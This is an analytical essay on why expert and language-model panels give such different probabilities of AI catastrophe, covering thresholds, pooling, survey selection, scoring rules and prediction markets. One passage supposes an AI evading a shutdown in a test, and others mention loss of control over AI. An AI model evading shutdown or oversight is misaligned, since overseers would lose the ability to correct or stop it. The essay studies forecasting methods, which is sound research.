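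The same mistake occurred in the GPT-5.1 panel, but there the one panellist that read the question correctly kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Both panels had the information they needed to find the error, but the feedback did not correct it in either panel. Rewording the question more clearly did correct it, and all ten first-round estimates for the least capable AI system were then within 6% of $550,000.

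Feedback also removed most of the variety that the invented identities were meant to provide. In the ransomware study, identities running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. The same identity running on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. By the end, five simulated experts on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement provides almost no evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models.

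Language-model panels may be most useful for testing questions before human experts see them. A panel costing a few dollars could have shown that some readers would interpret $100 billion in losses as a five-year total and others as the cost of a single disaster. The organisers could then have fixed the wording before 272 people spent three months answering.

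## Why panels give such different probabilities of AI catastrophe

In late 2025, the Delphi panel gave an average probability of 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by September 2030. About half a year later, another panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about 72 times lower. The two panels answered different questions, had different members and pooled their answers differently, so the gap is not clear evidence that feedback between rounds, which only the Delphi panel had seen, pushed its estimate up.

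### The 2026 figures

The 0.3% comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 chosen experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. They answer a survey every month and explain their answers in writing, but nobody asks them to reach a consensus. The panel did not answer any question from its first survey again until nine months later (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). LEAP's catastrophe forecasts, from May and June 2026, are therefore much like a Delphi panel's first-round answers, although members could have read the published results of earlier surveys.

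The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from AI systems. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading language models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its own probabilities every week. The models don't discuss their answers, but they may find LEAP's published figures online, so their forecasts may not be independent of LEAP's.

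| | What counts as a catastrophe | Deadline | Probability | Pooling | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to such things as democracy or privacy | September 2030 | 21.5% | Mean | Yes |
| LEAP experts, smaller event | An event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | Median | No |
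| LEAP experts, global catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.3% | Median | No |
| | | 2050 | 2% | | |
| AIRO, global catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.47% | Median | No |
| | | 2050 | 6% | | |

Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold and 16 million times LEAP's smaller one.

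### One panel, two thresholds

LEAP's experts gave 62% for the smaller event by 2050 and 2% for the global catastrophe. The same panel gave both answers in the same survey, without feedback, so the 31-fold difference comes from the threshold.

Comparing the 62% with the Delphi figure requires an earlier deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the smaller event would happen if it happened at all, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031. This gives:

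P(event by 2031) ≈ 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15

Multiplying two medians only roughly estimates what the typical expert believes. The institute's wording is also unclear about whether the one-in-four chance already accounts for the possibility that no such event happens. If it does, the figure is 25% instead of 15%. Both figures are close to the Delphi panel's 21.5%.

The questions still differ in ways that should have opposite effects on the estimates. LEAP's question should get a higher probability because 50 deaths are enough and any AI-driven event counts, whereas the Delphi panel's 21.5% covers only one of 24 categories of risk. But the Delphi panel assumed that nobody would add safeguards and could count intangible harm, such as the loss of privacy, which should raise its estimate. LEAP's experts were forecasting what will happen with whatever safeguards people adopt. When the Delphi experts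 assumed pragmatic safeguards, their estimate fell to 12%, slightly below LEAP's 15%.

Whether the two panels disagree depends on which part of the threshold the Delphi experts had in mind. Their answers are compatible with LEAP's if they were thinking of $100 billion in losses. But if they were thinking of a million deaths, they were far more worried than LEAP's experts, who gave a probability of only about 15% to an event that could kill as few as 50 people.

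The thresholds equate a death with very different financial losses. Dividing the losses by the deaths gives $2 billion per death for LEAP's smaller event and $100,000 for the Delphi study. One of AIRO's thresholds for less extreme harm is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which is $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to $2.2 trillion, 22 times the Delphi study's financial threshold. An AI disaster would therefore probably meet LEAP's threshold through deaths, but could much more easily meet the Delphi study's through financial losses.

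News reports can hide this difference. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with one-in-five odds that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". That sentence does not indicate that financial losses alone could count.

LEAP's forecasts show that cybercrime losses could easily reach the financial threshold if experts added them up over five years, as some Delphi panellists apparently did. Assuming slow AI progress, the typical LEAP expert expected losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating linearly between those years gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. Someone who blamed AI for 60% of that would consider a catastrophe nearly certain, even with no single disaster and no deaths.

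Estimates also depend on how fast panelists expect AI to progress. LEAP's experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1% if it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Two panels could therefore agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still differ twelvefold because they expect different rates of progress.

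### How pooling changes the figure

If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and two put it at 50%, three common ways of combining their answers give very different results.

| Pooling method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% |
| Mean | 10.8% |

To take the geometric mean of the odds, we convert 1% to 1/99 and 50% to 1. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives about 0.025, which corresponds to a probability of 2.5%.

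The median describes a typical expert, and here it would stay at 1% even if the two worried experts said 99%. The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each of the ten experts is equally likely to be right. The two worried experts contribute 10 of its 10.8 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds falls between the median and the mean because it uses ratios between estimates instead of differences.

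Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study reports the mean, while the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported medians. LEAP, by Murphy and colleagues, also normally reports the median, and uses the mean only where an expert's answers must add up to 100%, such as probabilities for several scenarios. If a minority of experts are much more worried than the rest, these choices raise the Delphi figure relative to the other two.

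A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much this can matter. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. If the Delphi experts' answers were equally skewed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 7%.

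The mean isn't always higher than the median. AIRO's four models gave probabilities between 1.5% and 7.5% for a global catastrophe by 2050, with a median of 6%. The two middle forecasts must therefore average 6%, so the mean of all four is about 5.3%, pulled down by the outlier at 1.5%.

Another problem with the geometric mean is that a single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pooled the tournament's extinction forecasts in several ways and left out the zeros. These made up 3–6% of the answers, depending on the kind of extinction, and most came from superforecasters. Leaving them out avoids this problem but removes the most sceptical answers.

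### Who answers the question

Surveys can miss sceptics who decline to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the organisers of the 2023 survey invited about 20,000 researchers. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Only 2,778 researchers, or about 14%, took part. Half of those asked about extinction put the probability at 5% or more, so the survey shows that opinion for only about 7% of the people invited. Those who didn't take part may have been less worried, or too busy to respond.

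People who choose to attend an event about AI risk may be much more worried than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at Harvard University, using a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and run their survey more than two years later, so the difference can't all be due to who attended. But it is hard to explain without a large difference between the two groups.

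The Delphi study had a milder version of this problem, since some of its experts were volunteers and each rated severity only in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts specialised in AI risk and had no record as forecasters. LEAP's organisers instead looked for prominent people policymakers would be likely to consult, and many of them don't work on catastrophic risk. Professional background seems to matter less, because differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant.

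One result of the Delphi study suggests that not all its specialists were preoccupied with their own subject. The organisers also asked the panel to choose, from 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Only 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, although 44% claimed expertise in it, so at least about half of those specialists left it out. They may still have thought it quite dangerous, since they could choose only three risks.

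Specialists don't always give high probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over five years, these figures amount to about 1.5% and 7%. The Delphi panel gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks combined, but its question covered many more ways to cause harm, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They do show that specialists can give much lower figures for a danger in their own field when the question specifies one kind of event and one measure of harm.

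Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts. In the 2022 tournament, their estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 was a sixth of the experts'. In LEAP, they gave the smaller event a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the general public. They may doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people but still expect it to cause serious accidents.

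### How the answer form affects the estimate

The largest known effect of question format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked the public for the probability of extinction from AI in two ways and got median estimates of 2% and one in 30 million. This 600,000-fold difference is far larger than the gap between the Delphi panel and LEAP. The second format made two changes, either of which could have caused the drop. It asked for odds of "1 in X" instead of a percentage, and it listed ten example probabilities, from a coin toss to the one-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The effect on experts would probably be smaller, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change estimates 600-fold.

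Participants could also anchor on numbers in the background material. The tournament gave them a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The experts' first median for extinction was 6%, close enough to suggest anchoring. But the superforecasters had the same list and gave 0.5%, so the list can't have determined the answers by itself.

The Delphi study's form had a different weakness. It asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, so an expert with no idea could divide them evenly and give catastrophe 20%. The experts were not simply doing this, since the average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 on the five-point scale and an even split would give 3. But even a partial shift towards an even split would greatly raise a small probability. An expert who believed the chance was 1% and moved a quarter of the way towards 20% would answer about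 6%. This could help explain why none of the 24 risks had a probability of catastrophe below 5%, even with safeguards, but the experts may also have really been that worried.

Organisers could test this by asking half of a panel to divide points among five levels and asking the other half only for the probability of catastrophe. If the two forms of the question gave very different answers, more feedback rounds would not show which was right. Organisers could also ask separately for the chance of a million deaths and the chance of $100 billion in losses.

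### How much feedback could explain

In the 2022 tournament, four months of discussion halved the experts' estimate of extinction from AI, the largest change in either group's median in the institute's two attempts at persuasion. If feedback had changed the Delphi panel's average by the same factor, it would explain little of the 72-fold gap between that average and LEAP's figure. Without feedback, the panel's average would have been 36 times LEAP's figure if feedback had doubled it, or 143 times if feedback had halved it.

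Feedback may well have lowered the Delphi panel's average. If most experts gave small probabilities and a few gave very large ones, the mean would fall as experts moved towards the middle of the group, as it did in the earlier example, from 11.6% to 8.3%. If feedback did lower the average, the panel's first-round figure was even further from LEAP's.

Studies with the same threshold also give similar figures with and without feedback. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030 from earlier forecasting tournaments, where participants discussed their forecasts at length and a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. Without feedback rounds, LEAP's experts gave 0.3% and AIRO's models gave 0.47%. The participants and dates differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but all these figures are far below 21.5%.

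Opinions about AI can also be stable for much longer than a Delphi study lasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact on society by 2040, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, using a ten-level scale on which electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. After nine months of news about AI, 74% were still within one level of their first answer. One level is a big difference on this scale, so some of these people may have changed their minds considerably, but the experts' average rose by only 0.20. There is no obvious reason why two rounds of histograms and comments would move a panel much more.

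The threshold is therefore the most plausible main cause of the gap, since changing it shifted the answers of LEAP's experts by a factor of 31 for 2050 and roughly 50 for around 2030. Pooling could add a factor of about three, and the choice of experts could add more. These factors can't simply be multiplied, because the Delphi threshold lies between LEAP's two thresholds and a worried minority affects both who answers and how skewed the answers are. Even so, together they could explain a gap of this size without any effect from feedback.

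Feedback may still have affected the 21.5%. The Delphi experts may have had less settled opinions than the tournament's participants, and seeing that colleagues had put 20 points on catastrophe could have made such an answer seem normal. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning experts to see feedback or to answer again without it, and asking both groups about LEAP's two thresholds as well as the Delphi study's. Comparing the groups would measure the effect of feedback, and comparing each person's answers across thresholds would measure the effect of the question.

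## Whether estimates can be tested when no outcome will be known

Randomly assigning experts to see feedback or not could show how much the feedback changes their estimates of AI risk, but not whether those estimates are right. Some critics think no method can show whether an estimate is right for a rare event decades away, and that governments should therefore not base policy on such estimates.

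### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do. The forecaster can also derive the probability from a theory both people accept, or point to a good record of past forecasts. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

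AI catastrophes have no base rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual comparisons, such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, are little help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe either, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use theory to extrapolate to large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

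No comparable theory covers AI, where the outcome depends on future technology and on how people govern it. Participants in the 2022 tournament explained their forecasts in writing, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that these explanations relied mostly on speculation, not quantitative models. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

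A good forecasting record also doesn't support an estimate if it comes from a different kind of question. Someone who had called several elections correctly would convince few people that aliens will land within a year if they gave no evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a number its author can't justify isn't an explanation. They don't object to using these forecasts in research or to guide private decisions.

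*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) makes a similar complaint about P(doom), the popular name for someone's probability that AI will destroy humanity. Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by defining events precisely, setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't work if the event would kill everyone. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that forecast world demand for computing power, perhaps correctly, but didn't seriously consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops.

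### How many forecasts a test would need

If the true chance of each of many unrelated events is 1%, and a panel correctly says so, it would need about 300 such forecasts for a 95% chance that at least one of the events happens. The Delphi study of AI risk covered 24 risks over five years. The last column of the table shows how long a panel would need if it forecast 24 new risks every five years and the risks were unrelated, which they are not.

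| True chance of each event | Forecasts needed for a 95% chance of at least one event | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 years |
| 1% | about 300 | 62 years |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 620 years |

Until a rare event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a high estimate of its probability from a low one. On a question where nothing happens, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009, a difference of about 0.0009. Forecasting 60% instead of 70% for an ordinary event that then happens worsens the score by 0.07, about as much as the combined difference on 79 of these rare-event questions. A forecaster's overall score is therefore almost no evidence of how well they judge small risks.

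If a forecaster gave each of 300 unrelated events a 3% chance and none happened, that would be strong evidence against the forecasts. The chance of such a run would be about one in 9,000 if 3% were right, compared with 41% if 0.3% were right. But it is hard to find that many unrelated questions about AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a tendency to overestimate rare events "empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing this forecaster is worse would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

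These figures depend on how the comparison is set up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event less than 1% likely. If both answered the same thousand questions, all about unrelated events with chances below 1%, the better forecaster would do better more than nine times out of ten on either score. Organisers could feasibly ask a thousand questions about, say, rare accidents and illnesses. That would test whether someone generally exaggerates small risks, but not whether they exaggerate the risk from AI.

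Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring inflates estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on an event that then happens, so they expect unsure forecasters to choose a number at the top of their range. But a forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected result on both scores by giving the average, about 0.5%. This is also the calibrated answer, since about one in 200 such events would happen.

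### Paying forecasters to predict one another

For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which compares each forecast with other people's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into separate groups and paying each person for coming close to another group's median. If everyone expects the others to be skilled and careful, the best way to predict the other group's median should be to work out the right answer.

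In a simplified example, three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the group could settle on any of the three.

Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains if the prize is worth the effort, at least one person always works hard and the others know it, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption looks doubtful for AI risk, since careful work has not brought the two camps to agreement.

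The same paper has a model of someone who cares both about the truth and about the prize. If *α* and *π* are the weights on these two aims, the best forecast is:

forecast = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

If the forecaster has no reason to think the others are biased, the two estimates in the formula are the same, and the forecaster does best by answering honestly. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 2%, expects the others to say 10%, and gives winning the prize three times as much weight as telling the truth will answer 8%.

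Suppose the true chance of an event is 2%, but the reference panel estimates 10% because its members all relied on the same misleading comparison. The table shows the scores three forecasters would get if organisers used squared distance from the panel's estimate, and their average scores if many such events could resolve. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the panel's 10% | Average Brier score if the true chance is 2% |
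|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0064 | 0.0196 |
| 6% | 0.0016 | 0.0212 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.0260 |

Reciprocal scoring ranks the three in exactly the wrong order. A second panel that had read the same papers would probably share the error, and the organisers might take the two panels' close agreement as a sign of success.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. The participants forecast ten things for the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the number of people vaccinated in India. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third prizes by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did significantly better than the third. When the researchers scored full ranges instead of best guesses, people paid for accuracy did slightly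 better than people paid for matching the superforecasters.

The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder. But the questions resolved in only about four weeks, participants had historical data, and the superforecasters they were trying to match were more accurate than any other group. Nobody knows whether a reference panel on AI catastrophe would be accurate.

In a second study in 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams could not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their pooled forecast of total Covid deaths that year was much too low, at 280,000 against just under 379,000, though the actual figure was within the range they had considered plausible. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but there had been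 almost 317,000 by the end of September.

Most participants seem to have answered honestly. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had departed from them only slightly. People may be less honest on questions where they expect other participants to be biased, and many people expect this about AI.

Reciprocal scoring also doesn't fit well with Delphi feedback. An expert who has seen the other group's median can score well by copying it, so organisers would have to keep the groups apart until everyone had answered. Published results cause a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a new tournament could start from the medians of the last one and adjust them slightly. Estimates from successive tournaments would then agree even if nobody had learned anything.

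### A prediction about experts reported as a probability

Asking people to predict an expert panel's opinion also makes the results easy to misread. An early LEAP survey described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid one, AI could outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress.

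Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from their answers to this question. Two experts could give the same answer while disagreeing by a factor of four about how likely rapid progress is.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 5% | 20% |
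| Share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened | 80% | 95% |
| Share that would choose "rapid" if it didn't | 20% | 5% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Experts A and B both estimate 23%, but A's figure comes mostly from doubts about the panel's judgment (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%) and B's mostly from the prospect of rapid progress (0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5%).

The institute corrected its report. It had chosen the question's wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Some respondents probably misread the question too, and one superforecaster said he had, so the 23% may combine answers to different questions. Organisers could avoid this by asking for both the probability and the vote share, even though they could score only the vote share.

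### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. People who chose a given answer then receive:

score = ln(actual share who chose it / share the group predicted)

Respondents also earn points for accurately predicting how others will answer. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone worried about AI will tend to expect more people to be worried than a sceptic does, and will therefore think the group underestimates how common worry is. Sceptics will likewise think the group underestimates how common scepticism is, so each person expects to score best by answering honestly. This works in theory if the group is large and its members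 share the same prior beliefs.

Suppose organisers ask 100 experts whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is above 5%. Thirty say yes, but the group had predicted that 20 would. Each expert who said yes scores ln(30/20) = 0.41, and each who said no scores ln(70/80) = −0.13. The minority scores higher, which would be an advantage over ordinary Delphi feedback, where a minority mainly sees that it is outnumbered.

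According to Karger and colleagues, a large online study in 2017 found that the method made survey answers more honest. But honest experts can still be wrong. Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to look for correct answers. This can work well when some people know a fact that others don't. For example, people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that many others will say Philadelphia, so more people answer Harrisburg than the group predicted.

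The dispute about AI risk has no obvious equivalent of Harrisburg, a decisive fact that only some respondents know. Each side of the adversarial collaboration could already summarise the other's arguments, so neither seemed to be missing such a fact. If worry proved more common than experts had predicted, the reason might just be that worried experts keep quiet about it at work.

### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

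Ordinary prediction markets struggle with distant catastrophes because traders must wait for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that doesn't need an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The organisers pay the last few traders a flat fee. They pay everyone else for how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast *r* in place of the truth:

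payment = *r* × ln(new / old) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

If a trader raises the forecast from 5% to 10% and the market closes at 20%, the trader earns 0.095. If it closes at 2%, the trader loses 0.039.

Paying people to agree with a later trader would not by itself make them honest, because they might exaggerate to influence that trader or shift their answers towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that these incentives disappear if the final trader comes late enough, because the new information arriving in between outweighs any one person's influence. Traders could still all repeat the same number, but they would earn nothing because nobody would improve on anyone else's forecast.

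The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, don't mind risk, start from the same prior beliefs and have independent pieces of information. The two AI camps seem to have very different priors. Their information isn't independent either, which can cause large errors. Suppose everyone starts at 2%, and one paper gives them reason to double the odds of a catastrophe, so the right forecast is 3.9%. If five traders who have read the paper forecast in turn, and each mistakes the earlier forecasts for new evidence, the odds double five times and the forecast reaches 39.5%. A final trader who makes the same mistake will confirm that figure, and the market will pay the others for it.

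Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on people, and they call such tests the most important next step. Others have tested a simpler version that pays traders according to the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, consider the worry that traders in such a market would guess what others think others will choose, as in Keynes's beauty contest. They expect traders to answer the question at face value instead, because the question is the only thing they can all be sure the others have in mind.

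Their experiment had only six participants, too few for statistical conclusions. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reports a later experiment in which self-resolving and ordinary markets were about equally accurate on average. This is encouraging, but such comparisons require questions whose answers eventually become known. In a market on AI catastrophe, traders would also know of prominent published estimates and could coordinate on one without thinking much about the question.

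### Breaking a distant question into parts

Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, which seldom melt down. Jackson and colleagues describe how the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided a meltdown into smaller failures that people could observe. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens when each safety system works or fails. If a pipe breaks once in a thousand years and the backup pump fails one time in a hundred, both should happen together once in 100,000 years if the failures are independent.

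The method requires engineers to know roughly how the system can fail. Jackson and colleagues think the method suits AI poorly, because the same system can do many different things in many different settings. A tree also leaves out any route to failure that its designers didn't think of, so a diagram that looks complete may omit most of the risk.

Forecasters can build similar trees from conditional questions. They might give a 60% chance that AI can run a large company by 2035, a 20% chance that such an AI evades a shutdown in a test, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if both happen. Multiplying these gives 0.6%. By 2035, people would know the answer to the first question and perhaps the second, and could replace those estimates with facts. But the 5% would still be as hard to check as the original question. If AI couldn't run a large company by 2035, nobody could score the other two forecasts.

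Uncertainty about each step can also make the total depend on how forecasters average. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when the steps are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose there are three steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. The ordinary mean for each step is 26%, which gives a total of 1.8%. The geometric mean is 10%, which gives a total of 0.1%. Commenters disputed Bates's use of geometric means. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, 1.8% is the right figure for making decisions.

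Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about whether a policy works. Suppose a strict AI law would halve the risk of catastrophe, but governments are more likely to pass it if AI turns out to be dangerous. Comparing the forecast risk with and without the law would then understate how much the law helps.

| | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
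| AI is dangerous (50% likely) | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| AI is fairly safe (50% likely) | 20% | 1% | 2% |

Across both cases, the chance of a catastrophe is 8.2% if the law passes and 5.6% if it doesn't, so the law looks harmful even though it halves the risk. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. But only one of the two futures, with the policy or without it, will happen, so nobody can observe the difference between them.

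Smaller harms from AI are easier to observe, and Harford thinks they might reveal something about larger ones. The AIRO dashboard includes forecasts of both. This resembles the asteroid method, but the estimate for large accidents depends heavily on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least ten people happen once a year. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, one that kills at least a million people will happen about once in 100,000 years. If they are only three times as rare, it will happen about once in 240 years. Researchers would need many accidents of different sizes to tell which rate is closer, and a loss of control over AI might not resemble any of those accidents.

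### Forecasts over decades

Tetlock and his colleagues provide some direct evidence on long-range forecasts. They analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster as the forecast range lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage at shorter range.

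Forecasting 25 years ahead can therefore sometimes work, and knowledge of the subject can help. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, and forecasters knew how often new nuclear powers had appeared in the past. AI changes quickly and has no comparable record. The forecasts also predate the selection of superforecasters, so they can't show whether people who do well over a few months would do equally well over decades.

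### How far AI forecasters' skill extends

AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plans to measure how much of this skill remains on unusual ones. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought the systems were still worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected better measurements within a few months.

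For questions about cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point. They can then compare the AI's forecasts with how often each outcome occurs with and without the change. The game lets them observe both futures, whereas in the real world only one ever happens. The game could also provide thousands of rare events, so researchers could test whether forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

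Forecasters are unlikely to be equally accurate about a game and the real world, because only the game has fixed rules. Alexander hopes only that moving from ordinary to causal questions will reduce accuracy by a similar amount in each. If AI forecasters did badly on causal questions even in Freeciv, that would be a good reason to distrust their answers about AI policy. A good result would be weaker evidence, because they could still fail on a subject unlike any they have been tested on.

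AI systems that match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions may still share their mistakes about AI progress. Alexander reports that, in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of forecasting accept many of these limits but think that vague judgments are worse. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let people see who is consistently right about AI progress. Someone who says only that AI "could" cause a catastrophe can never be wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger and colleagues) argues that even modest gains in accuracy, limited to forecasts of the next one to five years, would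 save many lives.

Governments also can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. On financial grounds alone, it is worth buying only if the chance of disaster is above 10%. A government that rejects it on these grounds has in effect judged the chance to be no higher than that, even if no one states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgment when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if such forecasts are unreliable.

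This reply shows that people need to make estimates, but not that a panel's estimates are calibrated. Writing a belief down as 21.5% makes it easier to criticise but no more accurate, and can make a guess look like a measurement. The argument about accountability applies best to questions whose outcomes will be known, and Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. For extinction, they recommend policies that would do more good than harm over a wide range of possible risks.

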